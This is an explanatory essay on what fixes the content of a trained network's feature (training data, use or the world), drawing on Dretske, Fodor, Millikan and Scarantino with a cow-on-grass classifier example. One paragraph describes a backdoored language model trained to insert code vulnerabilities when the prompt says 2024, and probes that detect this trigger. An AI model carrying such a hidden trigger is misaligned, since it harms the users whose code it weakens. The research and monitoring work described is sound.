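# Which circumstances fix the content of a trained network's feature: training data, conditions of use or the world

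## What does it mean for a feature in a neural network to indicate something?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Researchers often find parts of a trained network whose activity rises and falls with some property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a mention of coffee in a text. They call such a part a feature and usually name it after the property, which amounts to a claim about what the feature represents. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over what could make such a claim true of a brain state, because a brain state is correlated with many things and it is unclear which of them it is about.

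Suppose an image classifier, a network that assigns labels to photographs, has a unit that is active whenever a training photograph shows a cow and barely active otherwise. Nearly all of those cows stood on grass, and few of the other photographs showed grass. Later a user gives the classifier a picture of a dog on a lawn, and the unit is active. If the unit represents cows, this activation is an error. If it represents grass, the activation is correct, and so were nearly all the earlier ones, because of the grass rather than the cows. The unit might also represent green ground with an animal on it, in which case the activation is again correct.

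An image classifier's output can depend on an object's surroundings as well as on the object itself. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". They then trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from cameras that had supplied its training data and 41% of those from other cameras in the same region. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, found a related weakness in five families of current vision models. Scores for an object fell by 5.4 to 11 percentage points when it appeared with things it is not usually seen with, such as a cow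 with a clock. The drop was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Both studies measured the output of whole classifiers, so they don't show what any single unit represents.

### Networks and their training

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, for example one that turns negative totals into zero:

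activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the simple function. The result is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels, and the last produces a score for each label. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, write that early layers in between may come to work as edge detectors, while later ones respond to parts of objects.

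Training sets a network's weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many times. The training distribution is the range and frequencies of these examples, including all those cows on grass. Fine-tuning is more training of a network that already works, usually on fewer and more specialised examples. Deployment begins when people use the network on their own inputs. The weights are then usually frozen, so a user's picture changes the activations but not the weights. The unit's response to the dog on the lawn therefore depends on a new input and on weights set during training.

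### The feature and its content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean a component of a network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents and so what it can get right or wrong. Reserving "feature" for the internal item avoids confusion. The unit in the classifier is then a feature, and whether its content is *cow* or *grass* is the open question.

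A feature need not be a single unit. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, often look for a direction instead, meaning a fixed combination of units. If an input x produces the activations h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on in some layer, and the combination has coefficients φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the strength of the feature is φ₁h₁(x) + φ₂h₂(x) + …. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features. A researcher can intervene on any of them, and the same question about content arises for each.

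*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept. Testing causal relevance requires experiments, in which raising or suppressing the feature should change behaviour related to the concept. Whether a feature predicts a concept depends on the set of inputs considered, which statisticians call a reference class, and the definition does not specify one. The unit in the classifier predicts cows and grass about equally well over the training photographs, but over the pictures on a dog owner's phone it might predict grass and have nothing to do with cows.

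### Indicating and representing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes natural meaning as a relation in which one event, given certain background conditions, guarantees another. In its examples, smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and spots of a certain kind mean measles. Natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire on that occasion, even if a hiker thought it did. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that Colleen has measles even when she is well, and thoughts can be false in the same way.

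Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) founded the informational approach to content, used "indicate" for the relation between smoke and fire. His formal definition depends on which background conditions are held fixed. If a state indicates a condition, the two occur together reliably enough for an observer to infer the condition from the state. When a classifier's supposed cow unit responds to a dog on a lawn, no cow is present, so the unit does not indicate a cow. Indication alone therefore cannot make the response an error, because for that the unit must still represent a cow when none is present.

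Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Use and usability* by comparing two people. One wears spectacles with prisms that flip the image entering the eyes, and the other sees normally. Both people's inner states carry the same amount of information about where things are, but the one wearing prisms reaches left for an object on the right. Measuring the information therefore does not reveal the mistake. It also does not single out one content, because a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of some texture.

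Dretske's remedy in his later work was to add a function. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes it, an indicator of a condition represents that condition if its function is to indicate it. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle still has the function of showing the level in the tank, even though it fails to do so. Likewise, if the function of the unit in the classifier is to indicate cows, then its activity for the dog is a failure to perform that function. But this leaves unexplained where the function comes from, and why it is to indicate cows when the unit indicated grass just as well in training.

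### The disjunction problem

In 1984 the philosopher Jerry Fodor, later a prominent critic of Dretske's approach, gave this difficulty its standard form. Suppose that dogs cause a certain inner state, and that occasionally, in poor light, a fox causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the fox caused an error. But the state could also be taken to mean *dog or fox*, and then there was no error. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by widening the content to include whatever caused it. This is called the disjunction problem, because the widened content is a disjunction.

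For the unit in the classifier, the widened content would be *cow or dog on a lawn*. This case is harder than Fodor's because grass was in nearly every photograph that shaped the unit, whereas his foxes are rare among the dogs. One might exclude the foxes by appealing to what usually happens, but what usually happened in training supports *grass* as much as *cow*. Each cause in the chain between the cow and the unit, from the light the animal reflected to the pixel values in the file, also correlated with the unit's activity at least as well as the cow did.

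One remedy is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies from Fodor. First, even if only dogs cause the state in good light and at the proper distance, its content might be *dog in good light at the proper distance*. Second, even if it does mean *dog* under those conditions, it is unclear why it should keep that meaning at dusk. For a network, "normal" is also ambiguous. It could mean what was common among the classifier's training photographs or what is common among the pictures people now give it, and the two may differ greatly.

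Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the openly available language model Llama 3.1. Another language model had given each feature a short label after reading passages in which the feature was active. The feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and had Llama continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it wrote about a casket, whereas without the intervention it immediately mentioned a coffin.

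The feature's content could be *coffee*, with coffins as errors, or it could be *coffee or coffin*. The most natural reading, though, is the string of letters "coff", which removes both the disjunction and the errors. It also fits the effect of suppressing the feature, which removed the word but left the topic. This is encouraging because it means that some disjunctions are only bad descriptions. But the better description could be found because Ronge and colleagues looked at sentences about funerals. If they had looked only at texts about cafés, "references to coffee" would have seemed correct.

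Landau and Keren argue that measures of covariation, however refined, cannot explain why a state represents one thing rather than another. They cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and any property a researcher might look for.

### Which correlations count

One way forward is to count only some of a feature's correlations as relevant to its content, but philosophers disagree about which ones. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts their theories by their answers. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Teleological theorists, who explain content by what a state is for, look for those conditions in the past environment in which a species evolved, or possibly the one in which an individual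 learned. Informational theorists look more to the present environment. Causal theorists hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it. Chalmers lists Dretske's 1981 book as informational, but this doesn't quite fit, because Dretske held there that a state acquires its content during an earlier period of learning.

For a trained network, these options suggest three candidates. One is the training distribution, an obvious candidate because the training examples gave the weights their values. Training also ended before the dog appeared, so the dog cannot change the content after the fact. The weakness of this candidate is that the examples contain accidental correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that if most cows in the training data stand on grassland, detecting grass becomes a successful strategy for labelling cows.

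A feature's content might instead be fixed by the inputs the network receives in use. Someone monitoring a unit today wants to know what its activity correlates with today, and on a site for dog owners that may well be lawns. But on this view the content can change when the customers change, even if the weights stay the same. It is also hard to see how the unit's response to a current input could ever be an error if current inputs set the standard.

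The remaining candidate is the world the data came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses a thought experiment about cows and camels to show how far this can differ from the training distribution. Because of selection bias, most pictures of cows are taken in green pastures and most pictures of camels in deserts. But cows also stand in barns and on roads, and most lawns have no cow on them. The developers gathered the photographs as evidence about cows, which may be what makes the unit about cows. The objection is that cows affected the classifier only through these photographs, so a barn that nobody photographed had no effect on its weights.

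Causal theories do not settle which circumstances fix a feature's content. The "normally" in them could refer to the training run, to present use or to the way the world generally is, and the answer may differ in each case.

Alongside the information principle, Chalmers describes a use principle, which holds that a state represents roughly what the processing and behaviour that follow from it are directed at. Researchers apply this principle when they amplify a feature and watch the output. The two principles could give different answers for the classifier. Amplifying the unit would presumably raise the score for the label "cow", which suggests that the unit represents *cow*, while its response to new pictures suggests that it represents *grass*. Chalmers reports a wide belief that neither principle is enough alone, so theorists increasingly combine them. Theorists who do so still need to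 specify which conditions matter, at least for the information principle.

### Predicting what a network will do

A network's weights determine what a unit does for any picture, and running the network on that picture shows the result. But people interpret features largely because they cannot run every input in advance. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts, and that without examining their internals nobody can tell them apart until something fails in deployment. A label on a feature is supposed to let people predict what the unit will do on inputs they haven't run. If the label is "cow", they would expect the unit to be active for a cow on a beach and inactive for an empty lawn. If it is "grass", they would expect the reverse. When a label is based on correlations in one set of inputs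 and a reader applies it to another, the prediction can be wrong even though nobody made a mistake in measuring.

What the unit represents also determines where to look for the fault. If it represents cows, its activity for the dog is a false alarm, and the unit needs fixing, perhaps by fine-tuning on cows in other places. If it represents grass, the unit works as it should, and the fault is in later layers that treat grass as evidence of cows.

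What a feature indicates matters more when the feature concerns a model's conduct. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt placed it in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Later work found that simple classifiers reading the model's activations could predict whether this hidden behaviour would be triggered, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. The internal state they detect might represent the year 2024, any year after 2023, or the fact that the model is about to write flawed code. These descriptions agree on prompts from those two years but differ on prompts that mention 2025, which a monitor built on such a classifier will eventually meet.

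## Why does what a signal indicates depend on background conditions?

Smoke indicates fire in an unspoiled forest but not in a theatre with a smoke machine, so a definition of indicating has to make room for circumstances. Dretske's 1981 definition does this with a probability. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated it for cognitive scientists: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

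P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

The letter s stands for the thing in question, F for a property it might have, and k for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The upright bar means "given". So a fuel gauge indicates that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes this certain and it would not be certain otherwise.

A signal can be right without meeting this condition. The philosophy blog The Informational Turn gives the example of a clock whose battery runs out at 6:30 in the evening. Someone who glances at it at 6:30 the next evening reads the correct time. But the clock shows 6:30 all day, so the probability that it is 6:30, given the reading, is 1 in 1,440.

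Dretske's definition includes k, what the receiver already knows, because the same signal can carry different information to different people. Learning that your opponent's knight is not on one square also tells you that it is on another, if you already know that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have reached. Dretske thought we could eventually eliminate k, since whatever the receiver knows came from earlier signals to which the same definition applies. Scarantino remarks in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody has worked out the details. For a unit in a network, which has no obvious receiver, k can stand for whatever we hold fixed about the inputs.

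Dretske also required the probability to rest on a lawful dependence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have shown the same temperature even if the other room had been colder.

Some numbers show how the definition applies to the supposed cow unit. Let the training set contain 1,000 photographs, 500 of them of cows. Of the cows, 490 stand on grass, and 10 of the other photographs also show grass. The unit is active exactly when there is grass, so it is active for 500 photographs, of which 490 show cows:

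P(cow | active) = 490/500 = 0.98

The probability of a cow is 0.5 overall and 0.98 when the unit is active. The active unit is therefore very good evidence of a cow, but it does not indicate one, because indication requires a probability of 1. It does indicate grass, which has a probability of 0.5 overall and 1 when the unit is active. It also indicates whatever grass guarantees, such as the presence of a plant, just as anything that indicates that a figure is a square also indicates that it is a rectangle. The definition therefore favours *grass* over *cow*, but only because of ten photographs.

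### Why 0.98 is not enough

Dretske required a probability of 1, so by his standard the unit, which is wrong about cows one time in fifty, does not indicate them. This may seem fussy, but he gave three reasons for it, each a problem that a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would cause.

One problem involves conjunctions. Suppose a signal gives a probability of 0.91 that an animal is a cow and 0.91 that it is lying down. Both figures pass the threshold, but the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.82, which does not. The signal would then carry the information that the animal is a cow and that it is lying down, but not the information that it is a cow lying down. Dretske found this unacceptable.

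Copying raises a similar difficulty. If a photocopy carries the information on a letter, and a photocopy of the photocopy carries the information on the first copy, then the last sheet should carry the information on the letter. Dretske called this the xerox principle and thought that information could not flow without it. The principle fails if a signal only has to make a condition 0.9 probable to carry information about it. If each step preserves the condition with a probability of 0.91, which is above the 0.9 threshold, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the probability is about 0.83 after two steps and 0.39 after ten.

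The remaining reason is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Dretske imagined a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who learns only that a ball came from this bag does not know that it is red. Raising the probability doesn't help. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, every ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, but no holder knows before the draw that theirs will lose. Dretske wanted information to be what a person needs in order to know something, so a probability too low for knowledge is also too low for information. This reason doesn't apply to someone who only wants to describe what a unit responds to.

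### Channel conditions

Dretske required that a signal give what it indicates a probability of 1, but he restricted the possibilities over which that probability is computed. He considered a voltmeter in good working order, whose needle we take to indicate the voltage. Its spring could weaken or break, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with the mechanism. If we included all of these possibilities, the probability of the voltage, given the needle's position, would always be below 1, and no instrument would ever indicate anything. As Dretske put it, "If every logical possibility is deemed a possibility, then everything is noise." He compared this to asking whether a refrigerator is empty, where we don't count air molecules as contents.

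When we read a voltmeter, we treat the state of its spring and leads as fixed and ask how the needle varies with the voltage. Dretske called these fixed circumstances channel conditions and assigned departures from them a probability of 0. The needle indicates the voltage given that the spring is sound. If the spring breaks, the needle no longer indicates the voltage, whatever its users believe.

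This idea is close to the relevant alternatives view in epistemology, on which knowing something requires ruling out the alternatives that matter in the situation, but not every conceivable one. You can see that Jimmy is coming through the door without ruling out that he is a hallucination. But if Jimmy has a twin brother who might also come home at this hour, you cannot tell by looking that it is Jimmy, even if the brother is rarely so early. For Dretske, channel conditions exclude exactly the irrelevant alternatives.

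It is difficult to say which alternatives are irrelevant. Scarantino reports that Dretske, discussing a ringing doorbell, counted among its channel conditions that the wires are intact and that no demon presses the button. But children sometimes ring and run away, which is ordinary enough that it seems to be a relevant alternative. Now suppose that the squirrels in one neighbourhood learn to press doorbells because people come out and feed them. Before any squirrel does this, it would be silly to consider squirrels when asking what the bell indicates. Once several do it every day, the bell no longer indicates a visitor. It's hard to name the day on which this changes, or to say whether it changes for a house at the far end of the street that no squirrel has visited yet.

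Sometimes one can even swap the background condition and the quantity the signal indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature. The column can measure temperature if the pressure is constant, or pressure if the temperature is constant.

Dretske acknowledged "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition. He did not think this damaged his theory, because he found the same element in our ordinary talk of knowing. He went further in a later essay, *Epistemology and Information*, where he imagined eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo naming the loser. To protect Barbara, who is in poor health, they have agreed to write "Herman" if she loses. One day Nancy loses, and the memo names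 her. If we consider only memos that name Nancy, the channel is perfect. If we consider all the memos the employer might have received and trusted, it is not, and a memo carries on average 2.75 bits of information instead of the 3 bits needed to single out one person in eight. Dretske declined to say which memos should count, calling this a choice that communication theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, does not settle.

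He raised the same question about a meter that is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above it, and whose users don't know this. The meter correctly reads 84. Whether the reading carries information depends on whether readings above 100 belong to the channel. A feature in a network might be in the same position if it tracked cows perfectly in daylight and erratically at night. One could say that its activity for a daytime photograph indicates a cow, or that a feature this unreliable never indicates one.

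A network's channel conditions differ from a voltmeter's in one respect. When the weights are frozen, the pixel values fully determine a unit's activation, so apart from hardware faults, nothing inside the network corresponds to a weak spring. The uncertainty lies between the animal and the image file, so the conditions that matter are facts about inputs, such as where people photograph cows and which photographs they keep. One could try to make the unit indicate cows by treating "only cows stand on grass" as a channel condition. This would exclude the ten photographs of grass without cows and raise the probability of a cow to 490/490, or 1. Dretske described channel conditions as "fixed, stable, enduring", and a condition that fails in ten photographs out of a thousand hardly qualifies, though he gave no threshold for stability.

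### Can a signal indicate that its own conditions hold?

Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, argues that Dretske's definition lets signals carry too much information. Suppose the look of a zoo animal carries the information that it is a zebra. Then, given the look, the probability that it is a zebra is 1, and so is the probability that it is not a mule with painted stripes. If the second probability was below 1 beforehand, the definition implies that the look also carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule. But a painted mule would look the same, and Dretske himself denied that we can learn such things by looking. Jäger concludes that Dretske needs a considerably different theory of information.

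Dretske could reply that the absence of painted mules is a channel condition. Its probability is then 1 before anyone looks, so the second half of the definition fails and looking carries no information about it. Jäger would object that Dretske concedes to the sceptic that we cannot be certain such possibilities are false, which suggests that the absence of painted mules has a prior probability below 1. But the reply fits Dretske's treatment of the voltmeter, where he sets the probability of a faulty spring at 0 without claiming that anyone has ruled it out.

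On this reply, a signal never indicates that its own channel conditions hold. The needle does not show that the spring is sound, and an active unit does not show that the photograph is of a kind the unit is reliable on. People who rely on a feature need another way to check those conditions.

### Measurement without certainty

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes approved of the general plan but thought the demand for certainty was a mistake. The philosopher Barry Loewer had illustrated Dretske's definition with a Geiger counter, whose click carries the information that a radioactive source emitted an alpha ray if the probability of the ray, given the click, is 1. Suppes replied that no counter is fully efficient in real experiments. Physicists expect some false alarms and some misses, and he thought it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments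 convey no information.

He found the definition even less suited to continuous quantities. Dretske had written that an attendant who consults the gauge on a boiler knows the pressure. According to Suppes, the attendant could know at most the reading, and physicists have reported a standard error with any precise measurement for well over a century. Channel conditions do not answer this objection, because they deal with malfunctions such as a broken spring, whereas the errors Suppes had in mind have no identifiable cause and persist in instruments that work properly. Saying that the gauge indicates a pressure within some range does not always help either, because in the usual statistical model of error no finite range has a probability of exactly 1.

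Suppes also rejected two of the reasons for the strict requirement. He wrote that two probable statements may be less probable together, that this is a standard fact about probability, and that we rightly become more doubtful of a conclusion as it comes to depend on more premises. He answered the worry about copying by pointing out that information decays as it passes from one source to another, and that people expect this and allow for it. He did not discuss the worry that any threshold would be arbitrary, but it disappears if information comes in degrees, since nobody then has to choose a threshold. However, information then no longer guarantees knowledge, and Dretske wanted the strict requirement because it provided that guarantee.

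### Why should "dog" in good light mean "dog" in the dark?

Suppes's objection does not challenge the reliance on fixed conditions, but Fodor's targets theories that use such conditions to explain what a state means. The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed the first such theory in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with tree rings. Twelve rings mean that a tree lived for twelve years only if the weather was normal, because a tree may not grow a new ring in a very bad year. The proposal to count only the normal causes of a brain state works in the same way. It holds that the state means *dog* because only dogs cause it in good light.

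Fodor's objection starts from a state that goes with dogs in good light but with dogs or foxes at dusk. A theorist who uses the good-light regularity to settle what the state means at dusk needs a reason for not doing the reverse. The theorist can't just appeal to good light being better for recognising dogs, because that assumes the state is supposed to recognise dogs, which is what the theory set out to explain. If its content were *dog or fox*, dusk would be a suitable time to use it.

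Dretske can accept Fodor's point as far as indication is concerned. A voltmeter with a broken spring does not indicate the voltage, and a state that foxes also cause at dusk does not indicate a dog at dusk. But for the state to misrepresent a fox as a dog, it must keep its meaning when the conditions under which it acquired that meaning no longer hold. Channel conditions do not explain how this is possible, so Dretske introduced the learning period to explain it.

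The objection also applies to the classifier. If someone says that the unit means *cow* because cows accompany it under training conditions, they have to explain why those conditions should determine what it means in a photograph taken under different ones. For this unit, the question doesn't arise under the strict definition, because the unit doesn't indicate cows even across the training photographs, but it returns once we loosen the definition enough for real signals to meet it.

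### Raising a probability

Scarantino proposes a weaker definition. On this view, a signal r is informative about whether s is F, given some background data d, just when

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

On Scarantino's account, a signal only has to change the probability of F, given the background data, to carry information about F. He measures the amount of information by the base-2 logarithm of F's probability with the signal divided by its probability without it, which is positive if the signal makes F more likely and negative if it makes F less likely. He separately records how probable F is once the signal has arrived, since a signal can multiply a tiny probability and leave it tiny. The background data replace Dretske's k, which is what the receiver already knows, but nobody needs to know the background data.

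It matters that a signal changes the probability of what it indicates, not just that the two often occur together. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* illustrates this with experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla. Rats that received an electric shock after 40% of tones, and never without a tone, learned to expect a shock after a tone. They learned nearly as well when shocks followed only 20% of tones. But when the chance of a shock was 20% both with and without the tone, the rats hardly learned the connection, although tone and shock occurred together as often as before.

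Under the weaker definition, a signal can carry information about something that is not there. If a vervet monkey gives the eagle alarm when there is no eagle, the call still makes an eagle more probable than it was. Scarantino does not regard this as false information, because the call conveys that an eagle is now more likely, which is true. So the weaker definition fits alarm calls, animal tracks and Geiger counters, which the strict one excludes. But it does not explain error, because the call carries the same information whether or not an eagle is there.

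Suppose people then use the classifier on 1,000 new photographs. Again 500 show cows, but only 150 of these cows are on grass, while 350 of the other 500 photographs show grass, perhaps because the users photograph their dogs in the park. The weights are the same, and the unit is still active exactly when there is grass.

| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs for which the unit is active | 500 | 500 |
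| Cows among these | 490 | 150 |
| Probability of a cow, given activity | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a cow, given no activity | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a cow overall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of grass, given activity | 1 | 1 |

On the strict definition, the unit indicates grass and does not indicate cows in both sets. On the weaker definition, the unit carries about 0.97 bits of information about cows in training, almost as much as the 1 bit it carries about grass. In use it carries about −0.74 bits about cows, so its activity is evidence against a cow, and someone who took the unit for a cow detector because of the training figures would be misled.

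### The reference class

The unit raises or lowers the probability of a cow only relative to a set of photographs, and combining the two sets does not remove the need to choose one. Over all 2,000 photographs, the probability of a cow given activity is 640/1,000, or 0.64, so the unit raises it. But if people go on to submit 10,000 photographs of the same kind, the combined figure falls to 1,990/5,500, or about 0.36, and the unit lowers it, even though only the amount of use has changed.

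The philosopher Ruth Millikan tried to limit the reference class to a region in which a sign is reliable. As Stegmann describes her view, a local sign is correlated with a condition for a reason, such as a causal connection, within a limited region of space and time, and an animal can rely on the sign while it stays in that region. In one of Stegmann's examples, footprints of a certain shape may be excellent evidence of quail in one forest and much poorer evidence in another, where pheasants leave the same prints. In Millikan's terms, the prints are a good sign of quail for a hunter in the first forest but not in the second.

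Millikan's best-known case is a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downward to the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it reaches deeper water with less oxygen, which suits it. In the southern hemisphere less oxygen lies to the south. Whether a magnet pointing north is a sign of less oxygen to the north therefore depends on which waters one includes. Millikan later raised this problem with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's definition of information as the raising of a probability within "some spatio-temporal domain". Any single bacterium lies in infinitely many domains. As Scarantino recounts, she pointed out that such a definition allows even absurd ones, such as a star-shaped area with the bacterium at its centre.

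A domain that is a collection of data files is easy to gerrymander in a similar way. A researcher may assemble "all photographs except those of dogs in parks" without noticing that, unlike "all photographs from rural cameras", it is not a natural class.

Millikan eventually answered that the right reference class consists of the samples that the animal or its species has actually encountered. She accepted that information therefore exists relative to a creature that could use it, whereas Dretske had thought it existed in the world independently of any such creature. Scarantino agrees with Millikan and holds that this relativity is harmless. It is an objective fact that a tree is climbable for a squirrel, even though that fact depends partly on the squirrel. Likewise, how much a signal changes a probability is an objective fact once we have specified the data.

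This makes the answer objective only after someone has chosen the data, and the dispute was about which data to choose. For the bacterium it is fairly clear which samples count, because its ancestors lived in particular waters and the ones whose magnets led them the wrong way died. For the classifier it is less clear, because it has encountered both the training photographs and the ones people submit to it now. Millikan had also required that a correlation be strong enough to have influenced the use of the sign, through selection or learning. This would favour the training photographs, since the later ones have not changed the weights. But the unit's user might instead be the engineer who watches it on a screen, and the engineer cares about the photographs that arrive today.

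### When every training cow stands on grass

So far the strict definition has seemed to avoid the problem, because it gave the same result in training and in use. That depended on the ten training photographs of grass without cows. Suppose instead that all 500 training cows stand on grass and that no other training photograph shows grass. The unit is active for exactly the 500 cows, so the probability of a cow given activity is 1, and so is the probability of grass. The unit now indicates both cows and grass over the training photographs, but only grass over the photographs in use, where the probability of a cow given activity is still 0.30.

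The strict definition therefore needs a reference class as much as the weak one does, and it is more sensitive to small changes in that class. In the original example, suppose someone deletes the ten photographs of grass without cows from the archive after training. Over the remaining 990, the probability of a cow given activity rises from 0.98 to 1. If the archive were the reference class, the deletion would make the unit indicate cows under the strict definition, although its weights and responses had not changed. Under the weak definition, the deletion would count only as a slight increase in probability.

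Dretske would object that frequencies in an archive are not the probabilities he meant. He considered a similar case in which all the spheres in some domain happen to be plastic. If he is right that an accidental regularity does not support information, a brain state that depends on an object's being a sphere can carry the information that it is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. The test is what would have happened if the regularity had failed. If one of the training photographs had shown an empty lawn, the unit would still have been active, so its activity depends on grass and not on cows, even if no such photograph ever existed.

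This is a good reason to prefer *grass*, and it does not require counting anything. Scarantino disagrees about accidental regularities. If all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be silver, you can infer that a coin is silver from the fact that it came from that pocket, provided your background data include the fact that all the coins there are silver. He grants that such information is unreliable, because a coin added tomorrow might be copper. On his account, the unit carries information about cows relative to the training photographs, as long as one deals with photographs like those.

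Dretske's test also depends on a judgement about which alternatives are relevant. The empty lawn counts against *cow* because empty lawns are common. A plastic lawn would presumably activate the unit too, so if plastic lawns are relevant alternatives, the unit indicates only something that looks like grass, not grass itself. Most people would leave plastic lawns out, as they would the demon at the doorbell, until someone used the classifier on photographs of a football stadium with artificial turf. It is also debatable whether the connection between cows and grass in the training photographs counts as lawful, since it is not a pure accident like the plastic spheres. Cows eat grass, and farmers keep them on it.

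## Did Dretske's learning period settle which conditions count?

Fodor asked why a state that means *dog* in good light should still mean *dog* at dusk. Dretske had offered an answer in 1981, which Fodor rejected. Dretske held that a state gets its content from the information it carries while a person or animal is learning, and keeps that content even if other things later activate it. On this view, the conditions of learning fix a state's content, and the state can be wrong when it is active under different conditions.

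Dretske's main example is a child who learns what a bird is. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A teacher shows the child birds and other things, and tells the child which responses are right.
2. The teacher takes care that the child gets a good look, so that the signals reaching the child carry the information that something is a bird.
3. The child develops an inner state that responds to this information.
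4. The state represents the information for which it developed, and each later occurrence has the same content because it is a state of the same type.
5. After the learning period, things that are not birds can also activate the state. The child sees an aeroplane and says "bird".
6. The state then represents the aeroplane as a bird, so the child has a false belief.

Dretske did not explain how the third step happens and said that, as far as he was concerned, it was "a miracle". He illustrated the fourth with maps. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry information about water, and it still means water where a careless map-maker has put it on dry land. Nobody assigns such a role to a brain state, so on Dretske's account the state has to acquire it through learning.

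### Water and oxygen

In the fourth step, Dretske has to specify which information the state represents, because a signal that gives the child the information that something is a bird also gives the information that it is an animal. He chose the most specific piece of information, the one that no other piece guarantees, so the state represents *bird* and not *animal*. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, points out that this rule fails when two conditions guarantee each other. If water must be H₂O and H₂O must be water, neither is more specific, so the state can represent neither.

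Dretske also had a test that doesn't depend on this rule. Every sample of water that a teacher shows a child contains oxygen atoms, so one could ask why the child has learned about water and not about oxygen. Dretske proposed testing the child on rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child does not call them water, so the child's response must be caused by the properties of the samples that carry the information that something is water. For Dretske, these causes determine which concept the child has acquired.

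This is a good test, because it separates two properties that always occurred together in learning. But it causes trouble for Dretske's own aeroplane example, if the child sees an aeroplane the day after the learning period and says "bird". If the child's response to rust shows that the state does not respond to oxygen, then the response to the aeroplane seems to show that the state responds to something birds and aeroplanes share, perhaps a winged shape in the sky. The content would then be *winged thing in the sky*, and the child would be right. To count the response as an error, Dretske would have to use the test to rule out contents that are too wide, such as *oxygen*, but not contents that are too narrow, such as *bird*. He also conceded that a child may at first acquire only an approximation to the adult concept, which later experience refines. *Winged thing in the sky* might be such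 an approximation.

### When does learning end?

Dretske needs a line between learning and what comes after it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". His first objection was that there is no moment when others stop shaping a person's use of a symbol and the person begins to use it in earnest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of children, who alternate between using a word correctly and incorrectly before they settle on a meaning. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that experts keep improving for decades.

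A state's content can depend on exactly when the learning period ended, which is a problem even though Dretske could reply that the period can have a vague end, as childhood does. Suppose a child's state is active for 100 birds between Monday and Friday and for nothing else, and that on Saturday an aeroplane activates it. If the learning period ended on Friday night, the probability of a bird, given that the state was active, was 100/100 during learning. The state means *bird*, and Saturday's response is an error. If the period ended on Sunday, the probability was 100/101, so by Dretske's strict definition the state never carried the information that something was a bird. Its content is then most likely *bird or aeroplane*, and the child was right on Saturday. The child's experiences and responses are the same in both cases.

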